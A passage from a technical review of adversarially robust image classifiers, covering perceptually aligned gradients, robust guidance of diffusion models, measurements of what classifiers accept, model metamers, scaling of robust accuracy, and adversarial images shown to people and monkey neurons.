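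Smith and colleagues also tested a formula that uses a network's ordinary and robust accuracy to predict how successful reconstruction will be. With the usual attack and judge, the formula fit a varied set of networks poorly, with a pseudo-$R^2$ of 0.317, where 1 would be perfect. With stronger attacks and the robust judge, the pseudo-$R^2$ rose to 0.740. This supports a link between robustness and recognizable reconstructions, but no people judged these faces, and the generator would have produced something face-like for any network.

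### Guiding other image generators

Robust classifiers can also steer image generators already trained to produce realistic pictures. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps until a picture remains. In classifier guidance, each step also follows the gradient of a classifier's log-probability for the wanted class $y$, $\nabla_{x_t} \ln p(y \mid x_t, t)$, where $x_t$ is the partly noisy picture at step $t$. In *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022) replaced the ordinary classifier with an adversarially trained one.

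The researchers argue that ordinary training leaves gradients largely unsupervised. Earlier work had proved that a classifier's input gradients can change arbitrarily while its accuracy and loss stay the same. Adversarial training removes this freedom, because the attack follows the gradients and the loss depends on where the attack ends up. The new classifier also had to work on noisy pictures, so they added noise to each training photograph before attacking it with an L2 budget of 0.5. They stopped each attack as soon as it succeeded so that it would not overwhelm the network early in training.

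They compared 50,000 ImageNet pictures from each method:

| Measure | No guidance | Ordinary classifier | Robust classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID (lower is better) | 5.91 | 2.97 | 2.85 |
| Precision | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Recall | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Precision is the share of generated pictures that fall within the range of real photographs, and recall is the share of real photographs that fall within the range of the generated ones. The robust classifier made the pictures more realistic but less varied, and its overall advantage was small.

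These measures depend on a classifier as well, and guidance by an ordinary classifier may act partly as an attack on it. Kawar and colleagues therefore also showed people 200 pairs of pictures, each pair made from the same random noise, one with each classifier, and asked which picture was more realistic and better matched the label. People favoured the robust classifier's picture in 40.4% of 5,018 answers and the ordinary classifier's in 32.4%, and saw no difference in the rest. The small margin is unsurprising, since the diffusion model determines most of each picture.

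*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (Bojan, Sellam and colleagues, November 2026) used a robust classifier that was not trained on object classes. The paper's generator turns noise into a picture by following a learned path, which is slightly wrong. Running the generator backwards from real photographs gives intermediate pictures that do lead to realistic results. The researchers trained the classifier to distinguish these from the intermediate pictures of normal generation, then used its gradient to correct the normally generated ones. On CIFAR-10, one correction lowered the FID from 4.34 to 3.57. Without adversarial training, the gradients were unstable and extra corrections helped inconsistently. A network trained to estimate the correction directly did slightly better than the classifier, with an FID of 3.45.

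Robust networks can also measure the distance between pictures. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) looks for a small, meaningful change to a picture that would alter an ordinary classifier's answer. If the search measures the size of the change in pixels, it tends to return an adversarial example. The paper's method instead measures how much the change alters a robust network's internal activity, and searches only pictures that a generator can produce. An invisible pattern barely affects the robust network, so it is no longer an easy way to change the classifier's answer. On three sets of pictures, the method did better than earlier ones that search through a generator.

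### Why robust gradients look like something

Adversarial training is not the only way to get recognizable pictures. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tried randomized smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by averaging its outputs over noisy copies of the picture:

$$\hat f(x) = \mathbb{E}_{u \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)}\left[ f(x + u) \right]$$

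If the averaged network gives its top class probability $p_1$ and the next class $p_2$, its answer provably stays the same for every perturbation with an L2 size below $\frac{\sigma}{2}(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2))$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into standard deviations of a bell curve. For noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ and probabilities of 90% and 10%, this limit is 0.64. The network's training used noisy pictures but no attacks.

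Kaur and colleagues raised the classifier's class scores with an L2 budget of 40, averaging the gradient over 20 noisy copies of the image at each step. The results resembled the target class, as they do for adversarially trained networks. Weak noise scattered pieces of the object across the image, while strong noise tended to produce a single object. Images made from random seeds often failed to form a coherent whole; one of a solar dish, for example, contained several overlapping dishes.

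The effect doesn't require much robustness either. In *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020) adversarially trained networks against only small perturbations. These networks weren't very robust, but their gradients were still perceptually aligned, and they classified normal pictures about as accurately as ordinary networks. Readable gradients therefore don't require the large loss of accuracy seen in strongly robust networks.

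Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the reverse direction by training classifiers with an objective that directly rewards aligned gradients. The classifiers became substantially more robust, and better alignment brought more robustness. Adding the objective to existing adversarial training methods improved those as well. Aligned gradients don't logically guarantee robustness. A linear classifier whose weights form a clear picture of a dog has a readable gradient, but if the weights are large, adding a faint image of a dog to the input is enough to change its answer. Robustness and alignment evidently go together in real networks for some further reason.

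*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) offers an explanation based on the small part of the input space that photographs occupy. It treats this part as a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. A change to a photograph can move it along the surface, towards other plausible photographs, or off the surface, towards static. The gradient splits into two corresponding parts, $\nabla f = \nabla_{\text{on}} f + \nabla_{\text{off}} f$.

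For a small random change $u$ with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the output changes by about $\nabla f \cdot u$, and the average square of that is $\sigma^2 \lVert \nabla f \rVert^2$. If only the part of $u$ that leads off the surface is applied, the average square is $\sigma^2 \lVert \nabla_{\text{off}} f \rVert^2$. The ratio of the two is

$$\rho = \frac{\lVert \nabla_{\text{off}} f \rVert^2}{\lVert \nabla f \rVert^2}$$

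This ratio measures both how sensitive the network is to changes that lead off the surface and how much of its gradient points off it. A network that hardly responds to such changes must have a gradient that lies almost entirely along the surface. If photographs of one class vary along about ten of 3,072 directions, a gradient in a random direction has 99.7% of its squared length off the surface. It will look like static even if the remaining 0.3% is a good drawing of a cat.

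Robust training penalizes sensitivity equally in every direction. Srinivas and colleagues explain that it still removes the off-surface part in particular because the network also has to classify photographs correctly. To do that, the network must stay sensitive to the differences between photographs of cats and photographs of dogs, which lie along the surface. It can lose its sensitivity to other changes without becoming less accurate on photographs.

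Their second theorem concerns the best possible classifier, one that knows exactly how likely each picture is within each class. If the classes are equally common, its gradient is

$$\nabla \ln p(y \mid x) = \nabla \ln p(x \mid y) - \sum_k p(k \mid x)\, \nabla \ln p(x \mid k)$$

Suppose the background of a picture is unrelated to whether it shows a cat or a dog. Then the background contributes the same amount to $\nabla \ln p(x \mid k)$ for every class, so it cancels. This leaves the part of the picture that distinguishes the classes, which the researchers call the signal. They propose that a gradient looks meaningful to people exactly when it lies within the signal.

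In their experiments, networks trained with attacks, smoothing or a penalty on large gradients were all more robust off the surface than along it. The greater this difference was, the more closely the networks' gradients resembled those of models trained to generate photographs. They also found that a network can be too robust. A network that gives the same answer for every picture is perfectly robust, but it can't tell one class from another.

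The proposal has trouble with patterns that predict the class but that people can't see. In the example of Tsipras and colleagues, the 10,000 weak features carry information about the class, so they are part of the signal. The best classifier relies on them, yet a person would see nothing recognizable in its gradient. Ilyas and colleagues' mislabelling experiment suggests that photographs contain such patterns too. The proposal can explain recognizable gradients only if robust training also suppresses the faint part of the signal, and that suppression again depends on the budget.

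The first theorem also covers only very small changes to pictures that already lie on the surface. Santurkar and colleagues' search starts from a coloured blur and moves up to 40 away from it. The theorem doesn't guarantee that each step ends near the surface, where the same reasoning would apply again, and small errors can accumulate over 60 steps. Even if the gradient adds real features of a solar dish, it doesn't limit how many dishes appear in the image.

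## What robust classifiers still accept that people reject

Searching for pictures that a robust network scores highly turns up one or a handful, but doesn't show what else the network would accept. Adversarial training makes a network keep its answer when a photograph changes in ways that people ignore, so the network misses fewer pictures that people would call cats. But the training objective penalizes the opposite error, labeling something a cat when no person would, only for pictures close to the training photographs.

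### Counting the directions in which accepted pictures vary

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli study this second kind of error. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class $c$ as the set of all valid pictures that the network assigns to it with more than 90% confidence:

$$\mathrm{PM}_c = \{\, x \in [0,1]^D : p_c(x) > 0.9 \,\}$$

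Here $D$ is the number of values in a picture. A manifold is normally a surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it, but strictly speaking, every nonempty perceptual manifold has all $D$ dimensions. This is because the probability changes continuously with the pixels, so a picture at 91% stays above 90% under any small enough change in any direction. The researchers instead estimate how many directions the manifold's members spread out in.

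To sample this set, they repeat their search from random static up to a million times. Their first estimate, the participation ratio, uses the variances $\lambda_j$ of these samples along $D$ perpendicular directions:

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left( \sum_j \lambda_j \right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

If samples vary equally along ten directions and not at all along the rest, the ratio is $10^2/10 = 10$. If one of the ten has nine times the variance of each of the other nine, the ratio falls to $18^2/90 = 3.6$, so it mostly reflects the directions with the most variance.

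The second estimate compares each sample's distance to its nearest neighbour, $r_1$, with its distance to the second nearest, $r_2$. In $d$ dimensions, the number of samples within a distance $r$ grows in proportion to $r^d$, which gives

$$P\left( r_2 / r_1 > \mu \right) = \mu^{-d}$$

For points on a flat sheet, the second-nearest neighbour is more than twice as far away as the nearest in a quarter of cases. In 20 dimensions this happens about once in a million. The researchers look for the dimension $d$ that best fits the distance ratios they observe. Too few samples make the estimate too low, so they treat their figures for networks as lower bounds.

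| Pictures | Values per picture | Participation ratio | Two-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | 3,072 | about 10 | about 20 |
| Accepted by a standard network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Accepted by CLIP as "a photo of a cat" | 3,072 | 2,650 | at least 412 |
| Photographs of one kind of scene | 150,528 | about 20 | about 45 |
| Accepted by CLIP as such a scene | 150,528 | over 135,000 | at least 3,450 |

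For CLIP, a picture counts as accepted if its similarity to the caption is at least 0.6. A caption of random keystrokes gave the same dimensions as captions like "a photo of a bedroom".

Salvatore and colleagues call the gap between the photographs and the pictures a classifier accepts "exponential misalignment", because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. A cube with sides of length 2 has a volume of 1,024 in ten dimensions and $2^{3060}$ in 3,060 dimensions.

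### From dimension to distance

If a set spreads out in nearly every direction, most pictures should lie close to it, including photographs of other things, which would explain why adversarial examples are so easy to find. The researchers make this idea precise by replacing the perceptual manifold with a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid with a random centre and asking how far a random picture is from it.

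Two random numbers between 0 and 1 have an average squared difference of 1/6. In each of the $D - d$ directions where the ellipsoid has no width, the picture is off by that full amount. In the other $d$ directions together, the picture lies about $\sqrt{d/6}$ from the centre, and the ellipsoid covers part of that distance. If $R$ is the root mean square of its radii, the expected squared distance is about

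$$\frac{D - d}{6} + \max\left( 0, \; \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R \right)^2$$

For a ten-dimensional ellipsoid in the space of CIFAR-10 pictures, the first term of the squared distance is about 510 alone, nearly the 512 between two random pictures. If the ellipsoid has all 3,072 dimensions, the first term is zero and the squared distance falls to about 50.

The second figure depends on the radii as well as the dimension, because a set has to be large as well as high-dimensional to be close to everything. With $R$ close to zero, an ellipsoid of 3,072 dimensions would be as far away as a single point, at a distance of 512. The researchers chose radii between 6 and 30 so that the largest ellipsoid had roughly the volume they had estimated for the standard network's perceptual manifold.

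### Eighteen networks

If this explanation is right, more robust networks should have perceptual manifolds that have fewer dimensions and lie farther from a random picture. Salvatore and colleagues confirmed both predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to about 74%. Even the most robust networks had an average participation ratio, a measure of dimension, of about 250, while photographs had about 10. The average squared distance from the random starting picture was about 600 for the lowest-dimensional manifolds and close to zero for the highest-dimensional ones. Searches that started from photographs of other classes gave slightly shorter distances.

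Nearly all the accepted pictures still look like static. In a network with 43% robust accuracy, the manifolds had participation ratios from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, and the researchers show no recognizable picture from it. At 60%, they point to a recognizable dog and horse, from manifolds with ratios of 307 and 289. At 71%, they point to a horse, a dog and a deer, with ratios of 140, 133 and 80. On ImageNet, the lower-dimensional manifolds of robust networks yielded textures and parts of objects, but standard networks yielded only static.

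These results look surprisingly poor next to those of Santurkar and colleagues, who got recognizable pictures from a robust network for a wide range of classes. Their search started from a coloured blur and took a fixed 60 steps, while this one starts from static and stops at 90%, so static that has little effect on the network's output can stay in the picture. The networks also differ, since Santurkar and colleagues trained theirs on larger photographs and with an L2 budget.

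The threshold also affects the comparison between networks. A standard network is often at least 95% confident about a photograph, so 90% is not unusual for it. Robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident about photographs they classify correctly, so a search with a 90% threshold must find images that score well above a typical photograph of the target class. For the horse class of the most robust network, the search never reached 90%. The low-dimensional manifolds may therefore leave out many ordinary photographs of their own class.

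### What the samples inherit from the noise

The high figures for standard networks need more caution. Because the search barely changes its starting picture in these networks, a million samples vary in nearly the same way as a million pictures of pure static. With $N$ samples of static, the participation ratio comes to about

$$\frac{D}{1 + D/N}$$

For $D = 3{,}072$ and a million samples, the formula gives 3,063. The standard network's figure was about 3,060, almost exactly what the researchers would have measured without running the search. On ImageNet, the formula gives about 130,800 for a million samples, and the standard ResNet-50's figure was just over 130,000.

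If the searches had started from flat colours instead, the starting pictures would have varied along only three directions, one each for red, green and blue. As long as small changes were enough to reach 90%, the participation ratio would then have been close to 3 for the same network and class. The ratio probably reflects where the search began more than what CLIP has learned about bedrooms, since it came out the same for a bedroom caption and for one made of random keystrokes.

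The experiment shows that nearly every random picture has an accepted one close by, but not how much of the space the network accepts. Suppose a network accepted only tiny balls scattered evenly through the space, with one near every random picture. The samples would have the same participation ratio, yet the balls could fill a negligible share of the volume, since halving a ball's radius in 3,072 dimensions divides its volume by $2^{3072}$. Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial errors fill broad regions, which suggests that real networks aren't like this.

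The robust networks' low figures can't come from the static in this way. They could still be underestimates if searches from many starting points tend to end at the same few peaks and miss other pictures the networks accept.

In an earlier measurement, reported in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) started from a training photograph rather than static. They took random flat slices through the photograph and searched each slice for a picture that the network would assign to a different class. In a room, a line and a flat sheet generally meet if both extend far enough, because their dimensions add up to three, while two lines generally miss each other. In the same way, CIFAR-10 images occupy a space of 3,072 dimensions, so if random 50-dimensional slices reliably meet the region that the network assigns to a class, that region behaves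 as if it had at least $3{,}072 - 50 = 3{,}022$ dimensions. For a ResNet on CIFAR-10, the dimension estimated this way was above 3,000 for every class.

The dimension this method measures also depends on how close a region is, because a nearby region is easier to hit. A solid ball with all 3,072 dimensions would appear to have only about 768 when measured from a point two radii from its centre. The method still confirms, without starting any search from static, that accepted regions surround photographs on nearly all sides.

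Other results in the same paper make it hard to treat low dimension as a sign of a human-like concept. Ordinarily trained networks had higher-dimensional regions when they were more robust to random noise and image corruptions, when they were wider, and when they had more training data. When Fort and colleagues trained a network on randomly shuffled labels, so that it could learn nothing general about cats, the dimension fell. None of these networks had adversarial training, so the results don't contradict the pattern across the 18 networks, but they do show that the dimension can fall for reasons unrelated to what people see.

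### Photographs and the pictures people would accept

The figure for people, about 10, is also too low because it describes only photographs of cats. People would also accept many pictures that nobody would ever take. For example, they would still recognize a cat behind a little film grain, and the grain can vary independently in every pixel.

Grain that faint would hardly change the participation ratio, but stronger noise around the cat would. Suppose each picture has a photograph of a cat in its middle quarter and different random static everywhere else. People would still see a small cat. If the photographs have a participation ratio of 10 and their pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25, the whole pictures have a ratio of about 230. That is close to the average for the most robust networks, which accept mostly static, even though every picture here contains a cat.

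Fort and colleagues report a participation ratio of 260 for the photographs, which would remove the gap. But they also report that about 98 directions account for 90% of the variance, which limits the ratio as defined above to $98/0.9^2$, or about 121. Their 260 must be either a different quantity or an error.

So the dimension figures don't measure how far apart the two concepts are. The static itself is better evidence of that, because anyone can see there is no cat in it.

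### Model metamers

None of this work systematically tested what people see in the pictures. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) did, using a related method. In colour vision, metamers are physically different lights that look the same to a person. A model metamer is an input that produces nearly the same activity inside a network as a given photograph. The researchers made them by matching activations, as Engstrom and colleagues had, but they started from white noise and matched activations at several stages of each network.

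Each stage of a network computes its output only from the stage before it, so a picture that matches a photograph at one stage also matches it at every later one. The researchers kept a metamer only if it matched its photograph much more closely than two random photographs match each other, and if the network gave both the same label. This is stricter than requiring 90% confidence in "cat", because the picture has to produce nearly the same output at the matched stage as one particular photograph of a cat.

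Groups of about twenty people then sorted photographs and metamers into 16 categories, where guessing would be right 6% of the time. For ten standard networks, people recognized fewer metamers from later stages, until they were close to guessing. Their wrong answers at the late stages had no consistent pattern, so the metamers didn't resemble another category either. The decline also occurred in the five of these networks that had trained on larger datasets, in networks that learned without labels, and in networks for recognizing spoken words, whose late-stage metamers sounded like noise.

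Adversarial training made the metamers considerably more recognizable in every version the researchers tried, while training with random changes of the same size did not. Adding a smoothness penalty to the search on a standard network also helped, but less than adversarial training. People still recognized late-stage metamers less often than photographs, and they can do fairly well on a task with 16 options even when the pictures are badly distorted.

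Whether a network had adversarial training affected the recognizability of its metamers much more than its degree of robustness did. Across 26 visual networks, robustness and recognizability correlated at 0.73, mostly because the adversarially trained networks did better than the others on both. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet were about equally robust, but one had much more recognizable metamers. The one with more recognizable metamers filtered out fine detail before each reduction in resolution, which removes one source of the speckle in pictures from ordinary networks.

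Feather and colleagues explain this result by comparing two sets of pictures. A network is robust if it gives the same label to a photograph and to every picture that people can't tell apart from it. The network's metamers, the pictures it treats like the photograph, are recognizable if people see the same kind of thing in all of them as in the photograph. A network can meet the first condition and fail the second by a wide margin. Robust accuracy doesn't measure the second condition, which is the important one for a system that searches for whatever scores highly on its learned concept.

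Much of what a network wrongly accepts is specific to that network. Other networks generally failed to recognize late-stage metamers of a standard ResNet-50, and their recognition rates for a given set of metamers closely tracked people's. If these errors differ between networks, an image that several networks all accept should contain fewer of them. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) found that single networks still gave unrecognizable late-stage metamers, but a search that switched between several networks every few steps could produce recognizable ones. Fort and colleagues similarly found in their slices that averaging the predictions of several networks was the only method they tried that both raised accuracy and lowered the dimension of the accepted regions.

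Metamers show that a network responds to some unrecognizable images as it does to the original photograph, but they aren't a representative sample of all the images that get that response. For late stages of standard networks, a gradient-free search in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) found equivalent images that were much more interpretable than metamers, even though they were farther from the original photograph. The paper measured interpretability using other networks, not people.

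### How far robust accuracy has come

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network correctly classified 45.8% of CIFAR-10 photographs after an attack that could change each pixel by up to eight brightness steps. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues reached 73.71% under the same limit by training a very large network on 500 million samples, most of them made by an image generator. In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still listed that network first for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests networks with a standard set of four attacks.

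Robust networks now lose less accuracy on normal photographs. The 2024 network gets 93.68% of them right, compared with 87.3% for the 2017 one. The 2024 network is only about one point below the standard network that Salvatore and colleagues tested, though it is larger and had far more training data. The best ordinary networks get nearly 100%. *VanillaBench* (2026), which examines how much accuracy 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks lose, warns that comparisons with the best ordinary networks mix the effect of adversarial training with differences in design.

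Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated how much further scale could take this method. They trained networks of many sizes on datasets of many sizes and fitted the loss with

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{M^{\beta}} + E$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $M$ is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but $E$ remains. The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited pictures as good as real ones. Getting to human level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. Their best network had used over $10^{21}$. A prediction that extends nearly a billionfold beyond the data is uncertain, and it applies only to this way of training.

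To find out why accuracy might level off below 100%, the researchers looked at the 2,629 attacked pictures that their best network got wrong. Three team members and GPT-4 each classified every picture. Assuming people would classify all the other attacked pictures correctly, average human accuracy was 90.46%, close to the predicted limit. The researchers judged 727 of the 2,629 pictures invalid because the original object was no longer recognizable. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class, often because the attack had produced a clear picture of that class.

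In those cases the network was arguably right and the benchmark wrong. Removing the invalid pictures raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the human figure to 96.46%. The other 1,902 errors were genuine, since people could still see the original object. The human sample was very small, with only three people, all from the research team. The attacks also targeted the network, so 90.46% doesn't measure how well people would resist attacks designed for them.

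### Changes the training did not include

These accuracies apply only to changes within the stated budget. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested 36 vision models with random noise, geometric masks, altered objects, image corruptions and changes of artistic style. Adversarial fine-tuning made ResNet-50 networks more robust to other structural changes but not to changes in colour.

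Adversarial training can also make a model worse at handling unusual inputs that aren't attacks. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) gives this as a reason not to train every model this way, and suggests that the method is best suited to models with a security purpose.

Text classifiers provide similar evidence. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) adversarially trained language models of several sizes as classifiers, for example to recognize spam, and aimed to bring the success rate of a strong attack below 10%. When the models trained on that attack, the number of examples they needed to reach the target fell with model size $N$ as $N^{-0.42}$, so a model ten times as large needed only about 38% as many. When they trained on a weaker attack that changes words at random, none reached the target, whatever their size.

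### Whether larger models see more like people

Scale without adversarial training helps somewhat. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, ten times as much training data lowered the success rate of the altered pictures by 3.2% on average across the 36 vision models, and a model ten times as large lowered it by 13.4%. The datasets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images, slightly more than four tenfold increases, so going from the smallest to the largest lowers the success rate by only about 13%. DINOv2, which was trained without labels on a carefully selected collection, did better than some models trained on much more data. The paper also compared the models with people and found that a gap remained. Its tests are easier than the attacks on RobustBench because they don't use gradients to search for a model's weaknesses.

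Letting a model compute for longer before it answers doesn't reliably help either. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* found that gains on normal inputs don't always carry over to attacked ones. Extra computation helped much more when training had already made the model somewhat robust, though most of these tests used small models.

Ordinary image classifiers rely heavily on texture, so they tend to label a cat's outline filled with elephant skin as an elephant, whereas people tend to call it a cat. Training on pictures whose textures have been replaced with those of paintings makes a network rely more on shape, but Feather and colleagues found that people recognized such a network's metamers no better than those of ordinary networks. Larger training sets improve performance on line drawings, silhouettes and other unusual pictures, but networks that did better on these pictures did not have more recognizable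 metamers either. A network can thus classify more pictures the way people do while still accepting static that looks just as strange to them.

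## The same search applied to human and animal vision

Human judgment has been the standard in all of these comparisons. Static that a network labels a cat counts as a mistake because people see no cat in it. Testing whether people's own concepts would hold up under the same search is harder, because nobody can compute the gradient of a person's answer. Estimating it by changing each value of a 224-by-224 color picture separately would take 150,528 answers for a single step. Researchers have instead optimized images against networks and shown them to people, to see whether the effects carry over, as adversarial examples made for one network can fool another. They have also optimized images directly against neurons in monkeys, using methods that need no gradient.

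### Steering what people report

The largest effects on people come from robust networks. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used a ResNet-50 to alter photographs of nine kinds of animal. They used one version with ordinary training and three with adversarial training, at L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. Some alterations were meant only to move a picture out of its correct class, and others to move it into a particular wrong class. The 119 participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, about as long as the eye rests on one spot, and then picked one of nine labels with no time limit.

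The researchers concentrated on changes with an L2 size of up to 30, whereas two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. A change of 30 spread evenly over a picture shifts every pixel value by about 20 out of 255 brightness steps, which is easy to see. But random noise of that size raises error rates only slightly, from 11.6% on unaltered photographs to 13.4%, according to the supplement to the published version, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*.

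When the network trained with a budget of 3 guided the change, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original class. Changes of the same size from the ordinary network had almost no effect. The networks trained with budgets of 1 and 10 were less effective. When the search aimed at a particular class, people chose that class 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in a real photograph of the intended class, up to the same distance, made no difference to people's answers.

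The search also worked on pictures unlike the training photographs. People chose the intended class 55% of the time when the search started from assorted internet pictures, and 70% when it started from noise. The 70% figure is less impressive than it looks because noise contains no other animal to compete with the intended one, and participants had to choose one of the nine classes even if the picture was unconvincing, as it often was for some classes.

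Changes of size 20 disrupted people's answers about as often when they saw a picture for 800 milliseconds as when they saw it for 200, even though 800 milliseconds is enough time to look at several parts of it.

Whether these answers are mistakes is debatable. The study counts an answer as disrupted if it differs from the label of the original photograph. But a search on a robust network tends to add visible features of the new class, and someone who sees a fish where the search has added one isn't misreading the picture. The experiment does show that pictures people put in different categories can be much closer together than two photographs usually are.

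### Smaller changes and shorter looks

A clearer test of human error needs changes that do not alter the picture's true class. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) searched for changes of up to 32 brightness steps that would fool ten networks at once. They gave each network an extra first layer that blurs the parts of the picture away from the centre, as the eye does. Their 38 participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns, and chose between two classes such as cat and dog.

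People made more mistakes on these pictures than on pictures with the same changes turned upside down. The inverted changes are just as strong, but they no longer line up with the picture, and they rarely fooled networks. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) puts the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points, apparently using the same data. In another test, Elsayed and colleagues gave participants only two wrong answers to choose from, such as "cat" and "dog" for a picture of an aeroplane altered towards "dog". Participants tended to pick the intended class, but the effect was no longer significant among the slower answers. With unlimited time, people generally gave altered pictures their original labels.

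Veerabadran and colleagues later removed the time limit and shrank the changes to between 2 and 16 brightness steps. They showed people two copies of one photograph, of an omelette for example, with one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". They asked some participants which copy looked more like a cat, and others which looked more like a truck. People chose the copy the networks favoured more often than chance, by 5 to 7 percentage points. Because their choices depended on the question, they can't simply have been picking the sharper or more distorted copy.

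With a change of 2 steps, people chose the predicted copy 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A network not used to make the pictures chose it 85.3% of the time. When people were asked what a single altered picture showed, they made relatively few errors even at 16 steps.

These small effects qualify the contrast that Ilyas and colleagues drew between patterns that networks use and patterns that people see. People seem to pick up some of the faint evidence that networks use, but give it very little weight. They found pictures altered by a vision transformer more convincing than those altered by a convolutional network, and the transformer's changes followed the edges in the photograph more closely. Some of what people responded to may therefore have been faint shape, which would make the evidence less foreign to human vision than it first appears.

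### Pictures evolved for living neurons

Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) ran this search on living neurons in awake macaque monkeys in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*. A trained generator produces a batch of pictures, the monkey looks at them, and electrodes record how strongly a neuron fires for each one. A genetic algorithm then combines and alters the generator inputs behind the pictures that drew the strongest responses to produce the next batch. The evolved pictures made neurons fire more strongly than large numbers of natural images did. Xiao and Kreiman (2020) later tested this method systematically on artificial networks in *XDream*.

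Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, applied the method to "face neurons", cells late in the visual system that fire much more for faces than for other objects. The evolved pictures drove these cells about as strongly as photographs of faces did. One cell fired at 26 spikes per second above its resting rate for human faces and at 64 for the picture evolved for it. The researchers then asked people whether each picture contained a face, and how face-like it was on a scale from 1 to 5:

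| Pictures | "Yes, there is a face" | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of faces | 94% | 4.9 |
| Faces redrawn by the generator | 84% | 3.1 |
| Evolved for face neurons | 19% | 1.6 |
| Evolved for other neurons | 11% | 1.4 |
| Photographs of other things | 5% | 1.2 |

The generator could draw faces that people recognized, so its limits don't explain the low ratings. Across ordinary pictures, the cells' firing rates rose with people's ratings, with an average correlation of 0.44. The evolved pictures broke this pattern by producing very high firing rates but getting low ratings, much as optimized pictures break the usual pattern for the scores of ordinary image classifiers. The experiment shows that a picture doesn't need to look like a face to make the cells fire strongly. It doesn't prove that the cells respond more to something other than a face, because faces made them fire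 about as strongly as the evolved pictures did.

Bardon and colleagues also point out that they compared monkey cells with human raters, and that a group of cells might represent faces better than any single cell does. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* bears on the second point. It reports recordings from face cells in eight monkeys that looked at objects in which people see faces. The cells responded more to these objects than to similar ones without an apparent face, but people's ratings of how face-like the objects were didn't explain the responses. A weighted sum of many cells' responses predicted the ratings only weakly.

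The appearance of the evolved picture depends heavily on the generator. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, ran two searches at once on the same neuron, one with a generator that tends to produce textures and one with BigGAN, which produces whole objects. For one neuron, the texture generator produced a brown curved surface, and BigGAN produced a birdlike creature on grass with a similar curve in its neck. The neuron fired about equally for both. In this late visual area, searches succeeded about equally often with either generator, in 67 and 65 of 106 attempts. In the earliest visual area of the cortex, all ten searches with the texture generator succeeded and all ten with BigGAN failed.

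Wang and Ponce conclude that the late neurons mostly respond to local features that can occur in many different scenes. If so, an evolved picture that looks nothing like a face isn't an error, because the neuron's function may never have been to detect whole faces. Researchers chose the name "face neuron", whereas an image classifier is trained on pictures labeled "dog", which is a much better reason to expect its "dog" score to track whether a picture shows a dog.

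### A cell's peak and a person's considered judgment

Barely noticeable changes to a picture can also change cells' activity a great deal. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, found that neurons in the primate visual system are about as sensitive to adversarial perturbations as robustly trained networks. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, used that sensitivity to control neural activity at groups of recording sites in three monkeys. On the first day they recorded each site's responses to thousands of photographs. Overnight they fitted a robust ResNet-50 to those responses and used it to alter new photographs, which they showed the monkey the next day.

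In one experiment, the researchers altered photographs to try to raise the activity at one of seven sites and leave the other six unchanged. One target site that had fired at 54 to 294 spikes per second for the unaltered photographs averaged 514 for the altered ones, while the other sites changed little. The researchers describe the alterations as nearly imperceptible and suggest that many different states of this brain area may correspond to the same percept. However, they judged the alterations by eye and didn't test whether the monkeys saw a difference.

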